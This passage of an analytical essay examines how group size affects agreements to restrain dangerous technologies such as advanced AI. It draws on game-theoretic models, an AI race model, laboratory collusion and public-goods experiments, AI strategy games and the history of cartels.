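Suppose the ten states of the first example have all agreed to hold back, and one of them builds for a year. As punishment, the other nine build the following year while the offender alone holds back. Each of the nine then gets 0.4. If they forgave the offender and resumed cooperation at once, each would get 3, so they will want to forgive. The offender can foresee this, so the threat doesn't deter it. In a group of three, the two punishing states still get 0.4 each, but resuming at once would bring them only 0.2,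 so they will carry out the threat, and nobody will breach. Three is again the largest group of such states that can sustain full cooperation. Barrett also considered milder punishments, in which only some of the states build, and proved that none of them could sustain full cooperation in a larger group.

The result depends on states being able to renegotiate freely and having no way to punish except by giving up their own restraint. But a government may carry out a threat even when doing so hurts it, to protect its reputation or because its own law requires it. Barrett points out that states can also use trade sanctions to punish a state that breaks the agreement or stays out of it, while keeping their own restraint. If sanctions do little harm to the states imposing them, a larger group can credibly threaten to use them.

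### When one builder is enough

In Barrett's model, each state that holds back adds the same amount to everyone's safety, so seven outsiders reduce the benefit without eliminating it. But if one escaped pathogen or one uncontrolled AI system would cause the whole disaster, safety depends on the least restrained actor, which economists call a weakest-link problem.

Suppose instead that each of the ten states gets the benefit of 4 only if all ten hold back. Holding back still lowers a state's payoff by 1. A state that expects the other nine to hold back gets 3 by joining them and nothing by building, so it will join. No state can free-ride, because the benefit disappears once any state builds. The dilemma has become an assurance game, in which all ten can keep the agreement if they trust one another.

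The more rivals a state has, the more it must trust each of them to hold back. With one rival, a state should hold back if it thinks the rival is at least 25 per cent likely to do the same. With four rivals, it must be about 71 per cent sure of each; with nine, 86 per cent; and with nineteen, 93 per cent. These figures assume that the rivals decide independently and that building brings no private reward beyond avoiding the cost of restraint. If the first to build wins a prize worth more than 3, a state will build even when it is certain that the others will not.

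A similar calculation gives the chance that an agreement fails. If each party has a 5 per cent chance of breaching over the life of the agreement, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or about 10 per cent for two parties, 23 per cent for five and 64 per cent for 20. For an agreement among 20 parties to be as safe as the one between two, each party's chance of breaching would have to be about 0.5 per cent.

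This formula assumes that the parties' breaches are independent, but often they are not. A technical discovery that makes the forbidden work cheap will tempt everyone at once, and so will a false rumour that a rival has started. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance of such a crisis, that each party then breaches with a probability of one half, and that nobody breaches otherwise. Each party's overall chance of breaching is still 5 per cent, but the chance of at least one breach is now 7.5 per cent with two parties and about 10 per cent with either five or 20. The breaches also come together, with an average of ten of the 20 parties building the technology in a crisis. If instead only one party at a time could profit from a breach, the chances would add up to 25 per cent for five parties and 100 per cent for 20.

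When one breach sets off others, as in an arms race, the agreement becomes harder to repair, but the chance of a first breach stays the same. For a weakest-link danger, where one party's breach is enough to cause the harm, the first breach may be all that matters.

### The most optimistic party decides

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a related problem, the unilateralist's curse, which can arise even when nobody is selfish. Several people can each take some action alone, such as publishing the recipe for a dangerous virus, and all of them want only what is best for everybody. Each makes an honest but imperfect estimate of whether publishing would do more good than harm, and publishes if they think it would. The outcome therefore depends on the most optimistic person, whose estimate is the most likely to be too high.

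Suppose that publishing would be harmful, with a value of −1, and that each scientist's estimate of that value has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A single scientist then has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly thinking publication worthwhile. The chance that at least one scientist makes this mistake is 29 per cent with two scientists, 58 per cent with five and 97 per cent with 20. These figures assume independent errors. If all 20 rely on the same flawed study, they will tend to be right or wrong together.

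Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg proposed that people who could each act alone should conform to the group's judgement, for instance by pooling their evidence, by voting, or by acting only when their own estimate of the action's value is well above zero. This is easier for a few people who know one another. It also requires each to know who else could act, which isn't always possible when research is secret. But if every member has a veto, the most pessimistic one can block something useful.

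A sceptic who doubts the danger can restart the race, and the unilateralist's curse makes this problem more serious as the number of developers grows. It is quite possible that two developers both take a danger seriously, but among 20, at least one is likely to think it exaggerated, even if the average opinion is correct and the same in both groups.

### A model of the race to build AI

More competitors can also make each one more careless. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) studies this effect in a model of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works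 as intended. If the AI doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster.

A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI and 0 if anybody causes a disaster. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. A team can overtake more skilled rivals by cutting corners when μ is small, but gains little from doing so when μ is large, because skill then mostly decides the race.

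When teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, a team that lowers its safety level slightly improves its chance of winning, and each extra win is worth more to it the greater the enmity. But it also makes a disaster more likely in the races it would have won anyway. In equilibrium these two effects balance at a safety level of μ/(*en*) for *n* teams, or at complete safety if that number is above 1. Safety falls as teams are added because each team has fewer wins to put at risk. With five teams, each would have won only one race in five anyway, compared with one in two when there are two teams.

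If every team knows every capability, the best team always wins, and its safety level depends on its lead over the runner-up. Suppose it leads by 0.3 and enmity is 1. It will choose a safety level of 0.3, because the runner-up could then win only by taking no precautions, which would ensure a disaster. If enmity is 0.5, the leader can choose 0.6. The runner-up could overtake it by dropping to 0.3, but would do no better by winning at that level than by letting the safer leader win. The leader is less careful because the runner-up could cut corners, even if it never does. With more teams, the best two are usually closer together, so the leader takes fewer precautions.

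The table below gives the probability of disaster from these formulas when μ is 2. At that value, the gap between the highest and lowest possible team capability is twice what a team can gain by dropping all its precautions.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% |
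| Only its own | 19% | 33% | 44% | 67% |
| Every team's | 23% | 42% | 45% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity raise the risk in this model, and information can too. Teams that know no one's capability, including their own, behave as if they were average, while a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take more risk. Armstrong and colleagues found that the danger is never greater when teams know no capabilities than when they know only their own or everyone's. Which of those last two is safer depends on the values of μ and *e*.

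Adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. If μ is 6 and enmity is 0.5, the risk falls from about 2 per cent with two teams to 0.5 per cent with five. If all capabilities are public, the same change raises the risk from 8 to 19 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues therefore favour mergers between teams in most circumstances, and think dividing teams would help only in very specific ones.

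The numbers themselves deserve little weight, because nobody has measured the enmity between AI developers or how much speed they gain by skipping precautions, and because in reality luck may let a weaker team win. The result about information also complicates enforcing an agreement. Verification tells the parties that their rivals are complying, but it may also tell them how close those rivals are. If the agreement then collapsed, the race might be more dangerous than one between parties who knew less about each other. Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy can interfere with the trust that agreements require.

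Every team in this model is committed to building and chooses only how carefully to build. The later models of Fudenberg and Koh and of Roussel and colleagues let the players wait, so joint restraint can be an equilibrium. But those results are for two players, and don't show how many more could join before restraint failed.

### Why a larger group may do as well

Some theorists reject the view that cooperation gets harder as the number of parties grows. Theorists disagree partly because they use different models for the same question. In *Choosing How to Cooperate*, Stone, Slantchev and London observe that international relations scholars have borrowed from both Olson's theory, in which members decide once, and the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and that their arguments often combine the two. The effect of adding parties in one model may not hold in the other.

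The economist Paul Pecorino argued in 1999 that repeated dealings can sustain cooperation even in very large groups, because the patience that members need does not rise towards its upper limit as the group grows. In Barrett's example, if each state threatens to build forever once any other builds, and everyone believes the threat, the lowest discount factor at which restraint is worthwhile is 0.75 with three states, 0.375 with five and only 0.17 with ten. A state that cheats saves its cost of 1 for a single period, but then loses the benefit of everyone else's restraint, which is greater in a larger group.

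Barrett and Pecorino therefore disagree mainly about whether states would carry out their threats. If ten states would each give up 3 a year to punish one offender, they can cooperate more easily than three states can, but if they would rather forgive, they can't cooperate fully. Pecorino's argument also assumes that the others would notice a breach, which is Olson's condition for an intermediate group. It therefore applies better to large, visible facilities than to work that one state among many could hide.

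Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray also questioned Olson's argument in a 2001 article on groups that compete for a prize. They showed that a larger group can be more effective even when its members must divide the prize, provided each member's effort becomes burdensome fast enough as it increases. A larger group can spread the work so that each member does less.

The relevant cost of restraint is the cost of delay. Suppose a firm loses 1 from a delay of one month, 4 from two months and 36 from six, because customers and staff leave at a growing rate. One firm that delays for six months loses 36, while six firms that each delay for one month lose 6 in total. The larger group therefore has a clear advantage if the danger depends on the industry's total activity, but not if it depends on how advanced the leading system is, because the leader must then do the waiting. States also cannot divide a ban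 on building a bomb among themselves, because each state either builds one or does not.

The political scientist Duncan Snidal (1991) argued that cooperation can be especially difficult between two states, because governments may care less about how much they gain than about whether they gain more than their rivals. If two states care only about that, they have no reason to make a deal that gives each of them 2 units, since neither gains on the other. When there are other states, both parties to the deal may gain on the rest. If each state compares itself with the average of all the others, and only the two parties benefit, each party's relative gain is 1 unit in a world of three states, 1.5 in a world of five and about 1.8 in a world of ten. Snidal concluded that concern for relative gains is a serious obstacle between two rivals but quickly becomes less important as the number of states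 grows.

Snidal's argument applies best to benefits that the parties can keep to themselves, as in a trade agreement. The benefits of restraint usually reach outsiders as well. Two states that slow down together may make everyone safer but lose ground to a third that carries on. The presence of other powers is then a new worry for the two states, whereas in Snidal's case it was a reason to cooperate. But if two powers are far ahead of all the others, each will watch mainly the other, and a deal that is good for both may fail because neither will accept the smaller share.

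The effect of a larger number also depends on whether more firms can build the technology or more of the firms that already can have joined the agreement. Suppose four firms have agreed to forgo a technology. If a fifth firm learns to build it and joins them, the four face another possible breach and, in the race model, usually a more careless contest if the agreement fails. If the fifth firm could already build it before joining, the number of capable firms stays the same and one fewer is outside the agreement. The agreement has five members in both cases but has become safer only in the second, and leaving the fifth firm out would not have made it any less able to build the technology.

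## Experiments with small and large groups

Economists have tested some of these predictions on paid volunteers, mostly students. In a laboratory they can change the number of players and keep the other rules the same, which historians of cartels and treaties cannot do. Many experiments that compare group sizes simulate markets, where restraint means producing little or charging a high price. The players again face a prisoner's dilemma.

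### Sellers who cannot talk

In *Two are few and four are many* (2004), Huck, Normann and Oechssler had players act as firms in markets of two to five. The players repeatedly chose how much to produce, without communicating. Pairs limited their output to some extent, but groups of four or more produced at least as much as independent competitors would.

Earlier experiments had left it unclear whether three firms behave differently from four. Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018), in *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies*, pooled the published results and ran two new experiments with 368 participants. They found that tacit collusion, in which firms hold back from competing without an explicit agreement, weakens as the number of firms rises from two to three and again from three to four.

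Oechssler, Roomets and Roth ran markets for 1,200 rounds to test whether larger groups just need more time to learn to limit their output. Pairs slowly learned to do so, but no four-firm market did so permanently. Average output in the four-firm markets stayed above the competitive equilibrium throughout.

### What talking adds

Rivals who want a restraint agreement can usually talk to one another, at least where the law allows it. *Explicit vs. tacit collusion* (Fonseca and Normann, 2012) measured how much talking helps, using 168 students in groups of two, four, six and eight. In each round every player named a price from 0 to 100. The player with the lowest price made all the sales, or split them equally with anyone who tied, and the others earned nothing. Production cost nothing, so the selling price equals the percentage of the maximum profit that the group earned. Most groups played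 29 rounds in silence and then 24 rounds with a minute of typed chat before each. Promises made in the chat were not binding.

*Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence* (Fonseca, Li and Normann, 2018) reports a similar experiment in which 180 students, in groups of two, four and six, chose quantities instead of prices. The table gives each group's average profit as a percentage of the most its members could have earned together.

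| Firms | Price game, silent | Price game, talking | Quantity game, silent | Quantity game, talking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 | 92.3 | 99.1 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 | 63.1 | 97.4 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 | 40.2 | 93.6 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 | – | – |

The silent groups' earnings in the quantity game overstate how much they cooperated, because firms that simply compete in that game still earn 89 per cent of the maximum in pairs, 64 per cent in fours and 49 per cent in sixes. Among the silent groups, only the pairs earned more than the competitive level for their size.

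In the price game, talking raised the selling price in all 24 markets that began in silence. Groups of four gained the most, 75 points, compared with 54 for groups of eight and 43 for pairs. Pairs already did fairly well in silence. Groups of eight found it hard to keep an agreement even when they could talk, but they still did about as well as pairs that could not.

In the quantity game, however, the number of firms made no significant difference once they could talk. Fonseca and colleagues suggest this may be because a firm that cheats in the price game leaves the others with nothing for that round, whereas in the quantity game it takes only part of their profit. A race in which the first to build wins nearly everything is closer to the price game, so the quantity game's better result for larger groups may not apply to it. The quantity game also included only six groups of six firms that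 could talk. These groups chose the output that was best for them jointly in 49 per cent of rounds, compared with 67 per cent for groups of four, so there may have been a real difference that was too small to detect with so few groups.

Talking helps partly because it lets participants settle the terms of the agreement. In 14 of the 24 markets in the price game, every firm charged 100 in the first round after the chat opened. The effect can also outlast the conversation. Fonseca and Normann let six other groups of four talk first and then switched off the chat. Prices in these groups drifted down over the silent rounds but still averaged 67, compared with 6 in groups that had not yet talked.

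One-way statements help much less than free communication. *The Relative Efficacy of Price Announcements and Express Communication for Collusion* compares players who could announce non-binding prices with players who could write to one another freely. Announcements helped firms reach a high price only when there were two of them and they were alike. A public pledge by an AI company is more like such an announcement than a negotiation, since rivals cannot use it to settle terms or resolve a dispute.

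A meta-analysis by the psychologist Daniel Balliet (2010) found that communication improves cooperation more in larger groups. He conceded that he had too few studies of large groups to test this thoroughly.

### How agreements broke down

In the price game, agreements broke down more often among six or eight firms than among two or four. When every firm in a group had charged 100, the chance that the price would fall in the next round was 8 per cent with two firms, 5 per cent with four, 15 per cent with six and 22 per cent with eight. Larger groups also recovered less often. Once the price had dropped below 99, the chance that it would return to 100 in the next round was 19 per cent with two firms, 9 per cent with four, 4 per cent with six and 1 per cent with eight.

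One group of eight kept the price at 100 for 12 rounds. Firm A then charged 99, apologised after another player threatened a price war, and charged 99 again in the next round, when Firm B undercut it at 98. Firm G warned, "this is your last chance before i start hitting 0". Firm E argued against punishment because everyone would earn more by returning to 100, and the others agreed to try. A third firm cheated in the next round, and Firm A and a fourth firm did so in the round after that. Two firms eventually cut their price to zero, but too late to restore the price of 100, and the price averaged 38 for the rest of the game. By the end, seven of the eight had cheated at least once.

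This is close to what Barrett's theory of renegotiation predicts: a large group will prefer forgiveness to a costly punishment, and its members will take advantage of that. The other markets give the theory some support. Groups of eight were more lenient after a breach, keeping the price at 99 or more in five cases out of seven, compared with one out of five for groups of four. But their agreements to charge 100 lasted fewer than four rounds on average, compared with 16 in groups of four. A dozen breaches are too few to establish that leniency shortened the agreements. Forgiveness also saved some agreements, since a group that talks can accept an apology or let the injured firm take the next round's profit.

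Five groups, including one with eight members, agreed to take turns being the cheapest seller, and nobody broke such an agreement. Each firm could see when its turn would come. Rivals who forgo a technology may have no similar way to share the gains, because a single turn at building it could end the agreement.

### Numbers or incentives

In most market experiments, adding a firm also changes how much each firm gains by colluding and by cheating. Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2021), in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, separated the effect of group size from that of these incentives in a study of 360 participants, who chose output for 20 rounds without talking.

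In one market experiment, researchers measured the incentive to collude by dividing a firm's gain from collusion by the extra gain from cheating on it. Under the usual rules, this ratio was 0.89 with two firms and 0.64 with four, and firms in smaller markets colluded more, as in earlier work. When the researchers adjusted the payoffs so that the ratio was 0.64 with two, three or four firms, the number of firms had no effect on average output or profit. The advantage of small groups in this kind of market therefore seems to come mainly from their stronger incentive to collude. If each party gets the full benefit of safety however many others share it, part of that advantage should disappear.

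But the adjustment also made each firm's profit depend on its rivals' average output, so a single cheat among three rivals did only a third of the damage that a lone rival could do by cheating to the same extent. Adding parties does not dilute the harm in this way when one careless builder can cause the whole disaster, so the result doesn't show that having more parties is harmless in that case.

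Experiments on public goods lead to a similar conclusion about incentives. Each player divides some tokens between a private account and a group account, and every token in the group account gives a return to every member, whoever contributed it. If a token is worth 1 in the private account and returns 0.3 to each member from the group account, a player who contributes it loses 0.7. The other members together gain 0.9 in a group of four and 29.7 in a group of 100.

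*Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision* (Isaac and Walker, 1988) compared groups of four and ten. As Olson predicted, the larger groups contributed less when members had to divide the benefit, so that each member's return fell as the group grew. When the return per member stayed the same, the difference disappeared.

Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994) extended the comparison to groups of 40 and 100 in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*. At a return of 0.3, these large groups achieved more of the possible benefit than the small ones, according to the summary in *Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism*. At a return of 0.75, group size made no significant difference. Players may have given more in large groups because each contribution did much more good there, although a purely selfish player would have given nothing in a group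 of either size.

These results count against the simple claim that large groups fail. But they concern a good that grows with each contribution, so a large group can do well even if many members give nothing. When members could pay to fine those who gave little, large groups again contributed at least as much as small ones, but contributions fell when members had trouble seeing what the others did.

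Large groups do much worse at a weakest-link problem. In a 1990 experiment by John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil, each player chose a level of effort, and everyone's reward depended on the lowest level anyone chose. All the players would have done best if everyone had chosen the highest level. Most pairs who kept the same partner throughout reached it, while groups of 14 to 16 soon fell to the lowest. Nobody could gain by free-riding, so the large groups failed because each player feared that someone else would choose a low level. This matches the arithmetic of the assurance game, in which a party with many rivals must be very sure of each one. Restraint over a technology that any one builder could turn into a disaster is more like this game than the token experiments.

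### A danger point that nobody can locate

Many disasters have a threshold of restraint, below which the disaster happens and above which everyone is safe. Whether the parties know where that threshold is can determine what kind of strategic problem they face.

Suppose ten parties would each lose 30 in a disaster that they can prevent only by supplying a total of 150 units of restraint. A party loses 1 for each unit it supplies. If the other nine supply 15 units each, the tenth does its share, because it would rather lose 15 than 30. If the others supply nothing, it has no reason to supply anything either. This is an assurance game, and the parties need only agree on who does what and trust one another to do it. No court or inspector has to punish cheating, because a party that falls short of its share brings on the disaster and loses 30 itself.

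Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 units, with every value equally likely. Each additional unit in that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth 0.3 to the party that supplies it but costs that party 1. Each party therefore does best to supply nothing, whatever the others do. Yet the same unit is worth 3 to the ten parties together, so all of them would be better off if each supplied 20 units and made disaster impossible. The parties are again in a prisoner's dilemma, even though the average threshold is still 150 and nobody doubts that the danger is real.

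Coordination still works when the uncertainty is small. If the threshold lies between 145 and 155, each unit lowers the chance of disaster by ten percentage points and is worth 3 to whoever supplies it, which is more than it costs. In this example, coordination fails once the range is wider than 30 units.

Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg tested this reasoning in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). Students in groups of ten could propose a target and pledge contributions before deciding how much to give. When they knew the threshold of contributions needed to avoid a simulated catastrophe, groups usually gave enough. Uncertainty about the catastrophe's severity made little difference, but uncertainty about the threshold caused cooperation to collapse, even though players still proposed ambitious targets. In *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty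 about climate tipping points* (2014), they varied the width of the range in which the threshold could lie. As the theory predicts, behaviour changed sharply at a critical width, with groups often avoiding the catastrophe when the range was narrower and almost always failing when it was wider.

Nobody knows how capable an AI system must be before its developers lose control of it, and estimates vary widely. If the experiments are a guide, persuading every developer that such a point exists will not be enough to make them stop short of it. Each may sincerely endorse the goal of stopping and still go a little further, because a single step adds only slightly to the risk. An agreement can set its own limit, such as a cap on computing power, but exceeding that limit does not itself cause the disaster, so the parties have to punish violations themselves.

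Having fewer parties can help. Suppose the ten parties in the example form two blocs of five, and each bloc decides as one. A bloc would lose 150 in a disaster, so with the threshold anywhere between 100 and 200, one more unit is worth 1.5 to it and costs 1. Mutual restraint is now stable at the same level of uncertainty that made it unstable among ten separate parties, because each bloc takes more of the harm into account. Two governments that care about their whole populations may be in this position, but two companies that count only their own losses are not. Barrett and Dannenberg kept their groups at ten, so their experiments did not test whether having fewer parties helps.

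### From the laboratory to AI strategy games

The players in the price experiment earned an average of £13.71 for about an hour. Higher stakes might make people more careful or more tempted to cheat. Some evidence suggests that experience matters less than one might fear. Israel Waichman and colleagues (2014) compared students with managers in markets of two and three firms, and Fonseca and colleagues report that students and managers behaved alike when they could talk freely.

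A larger problem is that the rules of these games exposed cheating and limited its gains. After every round in the price game, each player saw what all the others had charged. A cheat could therefore gain for at most one round before the others could respond, and could never gain enough to eliminate them. Fonseca and Normann point out that their firms were identical, faced no uncertainty and received complete information. So when groups of six or eight that could talk failed, they did so despite perfect verification. The groups' successes are weak evidence about rivals who can cheat in secret for a year, or who might win a decisive lead by doing so.

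Strategy exercises restore some of these features. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI, teams act as governments and technology companies over several simulated years. They choose what to research, negotiate with other teams and respond to events. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. International agreements emerged repeatedly, as did doubts about how robust they were. Cybersecurity was often critical, since a team that leads in research may lose its advantage if others can steal its work. Unexpected crises could also change the course of a game.

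Such exercises are good for finding ways an agreement could fail that a simple payoff table leaves out, but they are much weaker evidence of how often agreements would fail. The designers decide how dangerous the technology is, how easily teams can steal it and what players can verify. People who choose to spend a day on an AI strategy game may also worry about the risks more than most executives or officials do. Facilitators' recollections can't provide a reliable success rate either. The 43 games were not a controlled comparison of small and large groups, so they don't show whether agreements would have lasted longer with fewer powers.

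## Cartels, and firms that agreed to hold back a product

Cartels are the best-documented agreements among rivals to show restraint, because investigators have seized documents and members have confessed in return for lower fines. Competition law in most rich countries forbids cartels, so a member whose partners cheat cannot turn to the courts. Before such laws spread, members of international cartels generally assumed that their contracts were legal but unenforceable. Cartel agreements therefore have to be self-enforcing, as agreements between states would be.

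### Size and lifespan

Stigler took it as a fact that collusion is impossible among large numbers of firms. Levenstein and Suslow (2006) reviewed decades of research in *What Determines Cartel Success?* and found some very large cartels, not all of which worked. An American beer cartel of the 1930s had more than 500 brewers and lasted nine years, with price wars every year.

Most cartels are much smaller. *An Empirical Survey of Price Fixing Conspiracies* (Hay and Kelley, 1974) covers 65 American cases. According to Levenstein and Suslow, 79 per cent of these had fewer than ten members, and the average was about seven, excluding four cases with 50 or more. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) covers 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. They had between two and 35 members, and 7.4 on average.

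These 81 cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of seven. Averages in the older studies ranged from 3.7 to 10 years, and lifespans varied widely within each study. About half the cartels ended within five years, while between 12 and 37 per cent lasted more than ten. A cartel in aluminium phosphide, a pesticide, collapsed after 11 months, but the De Beers diamond cartel lasted a century before it first broke down. Seven years is short for an agreement meant to be permanent, but it could be enough for one meant to give safety research time to catch up.

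Small cartels did not clearly outlast large ones. In an American study by Richard Posner, 52 per cent of cartels with ten or fewer members lasted at least six years, compared with 64 per cent of larger ones. Only 28 cartels were in the larger group, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Among the 81 international cartels, each additional member was associated with a 6 per cent lower risk of breaking up from within, but this could also be due to chance, and the margin of error includes a 6 per cent higher risk. If the higher figure were correct, a cartel of ten would be about one and a half times as likely to break up in a given year as a cartel of three.

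Larger cartels seem to need somebody to run the agreement, which a few rivals can apparently manage themselves. In figures from Connor (2011), cartels with third-party support averaged 15.5 firms, and those with no known third party averaged 4.7. Levenstein and Suslow reviewed international cartels of the 1990s and found that a trade association or a government played a key role whenever there were more than about half a dozen firms.

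### The cartels that nobody caught

Most of these samples contain only cartels that the authorities caught, which could bias the average durations in either direction. A cartel that fell apart after a few months probably left little evidence, so the averages may be too high. But the best-run cartels may never have been discovered, and many of those in the samples would have lasted longer if prosecutors had not ended them. Official dates are also unreliable, since authorities count only the years they can prove, and in American plea bargains they negotiate those years with the defendants.

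A more serious problem for comparing small and large groups is that no sample includes the agreements that rivals failed to reach. Suppose that half of three-firm industries form a cartel but only 5% of 20-firm industries do, and that those few have unusually favourable conditions. The large cartels might then last as long as the small ones, even though having more firms made collusion much harder. Fearon found the same bias in studies of international negotiations.

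Cartels that were legal at the time avoid part of the problem, because governments kept registers of them. The economist George Symeonidis compared 71 British industries that had registered agreements under a 1956 law with 80 that had none. Collusion was more common in more concentrated industries up to a point, and less common beyond it. Firms in the most concentrated industries may not have needed a formal agreement, or one of them may have been too dominant to want one. Nearly all the British cartels relied on trade associations, which could operate openly. The British evidence therefore supports the view that many firms can collude with the help of a lawful organisation, but it doesn't show that they can do so without one.

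### What ended them

Authorities discovered and broke up 49 of the 81 international cartels without a voluntary confession from a member. Another 17 ended when a member came forward in return for amnesty. Only six ended mainly because of cheating and seven because outsiders had taken too much of the market. The cause is unknown in the other two.

The 17 confessions came from leniency programmes, under which the first member to report a cartel can avoid punishment. In 1993 the United States made amnesty automatic for a firm that came forward before an investigation began, and applications rose from about one a year to about two a month. The European Commission adopted its own programme in 1996 and strengthened it in 2002. These programmes make each member worry that another will confess first, even if all of them would rather continue the cartel.

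Firms weigh what they would lose by confessing. When the chemical company Rhône-Poulenc was under investigation for fixing vitamin prices, it also told the authorities about a cartel in methionine, an animal feed additive, but not about a third cartel, in methylglucamine. The methionine cartel was no longer worth much, because Monsanto had entered the market and refused to join. The two members of the methylglucamine cartel controlled the whole world market. Levenstein and Suslow therefore treat a voluntary confession as a form of defection. By that definition, defection ended 23 of the 79 cartels whose cause of breakup is known.

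In historical case studies of 50 cartel episodes in 19 industries, many involving legal cartels, Levenstein and Suslow found that the entry of new firms ended just over a third, disputes over terms ended about a quarter, and secret cheating ended only three. In larger statistical studies of international cartels, cheating and disagreement, which the studies don't separate, account for between 24 and 59 per cent of breakdowns. The case studies suggest that open disputes over who should get what are a more serious threat than secret cheating, as Fearon argued for arms control.

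Outsiders can destroy a cartel quickly. Chinese producers' share of the world market for vitamin B6 rose from 3 per cent in 1991 to 48 per cent in 1993, and the cartel's members gave up in 1994.

The evidence on economic shocks is mixed. Between the world wars, unstable demand shortened cartels' lives, and it mattered more than industry structure or how the cartel was organised. It made no clear difference to the 81 more recent cartels, but none of those went through anything like the Great Depression. Some studies also find that rapid growth makes collusion less common or shorter-lived, perhaps because it attracts new firms. This suggests that restraint would be harder to agree on or sustain in a young, fast-growing industry.

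Cartels were also more likely to break up from within when a member was in financial trouble. The risk was more than three times as high when one member earned too little to cover its interest payments. A firm that may soon go bankrupt has little reason to protect future profits, as the theory of repeated games predicts. General interest rates had no clear effect on the international cartels, but Levenstein and Suslow found in *Price-Fixing Hits Home* that high real rates made breakups more likely among over 500 American cartels prosecuted between 1961 and 2013.

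### Quotas, auditors and mild punishments

Many cartels gave each member a sales quota and had to deal with firms that exceeded it. In the vitamin A cartel, a firm ahead of its quota had to slow its sales. If it was still well ahead at the end of the year, it had to buy vitamins from members that had sold too little. Citric acid producers had a similar rule. Their senior executives, nicknamed "the masters", set the general policy, while lower-level managers, "the sherpas", exchanged sales figures every month.

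Such a scheme avoids much of the problem that Green and Porter described, in which firms can't tell cheating from bad luck. A member that oversells has to compensate the others whether it did so deliberately or because its customers happened to order more, so nobody has to prove bad faith or start a price war.

The rule works only if members report their sales honestly. Members of a European cartel in insulated heating pipes had their auditors certify each year's sales, then exchanged the certificates. European makers of cartonboard, a packaging material, sent reports on orders, production, sales and capacity to Fides, a company in Zurich, which added up the figures and returned only totals. This arrangement resembles the outside inspectorate that Coe and Vaynman proposed for arms control. But totals can show only that somebody has produced too much, not who did. Some members also checked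 on one another without asking. Hoffmann-La Roche was able to track the vitamin B2 sales of its Japanese partner, Takeda, through Japan's official export statistics because Takeda was the only cartel member producing there.

The table shows how common several of these practices were among the 81 cartels, and the relative risk that a cartel with each practice would break up from within. A relative risk of 0.5 means a cartel with the practice was half as likely to do so in any given year as a similar cartel without it.

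| Practice | Share of cartels | Relative risk of breakup from within |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed scheme for compensation | 33% | 0.14 |
| Trade association helped run the cartel | 31% | 0.22 |
| Divided up territories or customers | 80% | 0.59 (could be chance) |
| Acted against outside competitors | 36% | 2.2 (could be chance) |
| Retaliated after cheating | 19% | 4.1 |

The compensation figure probably overstates how much compensation schemes help cartels last. A cartel needs some trust to adopt such a scheme, and the trust itself may have kept it together. Levenstein and Suslow also counted a cartel as having a scheme if it used one at any time, and long-lived cartels had more time to adopt one. Retaliation may also be a sign that a cartel is failing, not the cause. Nearly all cartels threatened retaliation, but successful ones seldom had to carry it out.

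When cartels did respond to cheating, they often did so mildly. In the American sugar industry, refiners set up an institute that heard accusations of cheating and let the accused firm defend itself. Outside the South, the other refiners either ignored proven violations or matched them, without starting a general price war. One executive in a cartel that sold graphite electrodes to steelmakers explained that a cheat might have to give up some tonnage elsewhere. These responses cost the other members little, so the threat to use them was believable. Barrett's large groups, by contrast, could punish only by abandoning their own restraint.

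### One member that carries the rest

A larger group may also depend on one dominant member. OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries, is the best-known example, though Levenstein and Suslow leave it out of their survey because governments have political aims as well as commercial ones. OPEC had 13 members when it introduced production quotas in 1982, during a slump in demand, and many exceeded their quotas. Saudi Arabia acted as the "swing producer", supporting the price by cutting its output from about 10 million barrels a day in 1981 to less than 3 million in the summer of 1985. It then stopped compensating for the others' overproduction and raised its output. By the following summer the price of oil had fallen by more than half.

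For several years Saudi Arabia provided most of OPEC's restraint, which is close to Olson's "exploitation" of the great by the small. It had enough at stake to bear the cost, but would not do so indefinitely. It could compensate for cheating by other members because the price depended only on the total supply of oil. In a weakest-link problem, no dominant party could compensate for others' cheating.

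### Light bulbs, smog and diesel exhaust

Price cartels restrict how much of a product their members sell. In a few cases firms have instead agreed to limit the technology itself.

In December 1924 the leading makers of light bulbs formed a cartel called Phoebus. Its members included Osram of Germany, Philips of the Netherlands and overseas affiliates of the American company General Electric. They divided up markets and agreed that an ordinary household bulb should last 1,000 hours, when many lasted 1,500 or more. Factories had to send samples to a central laboratory in Switzerland, and members paid fines if their bulbs lasted too long. According to the historian Markus Krajewski, the average life of the bulbs fell from 1,800 hours in 1926 to 1,205 hours in 1933–34.

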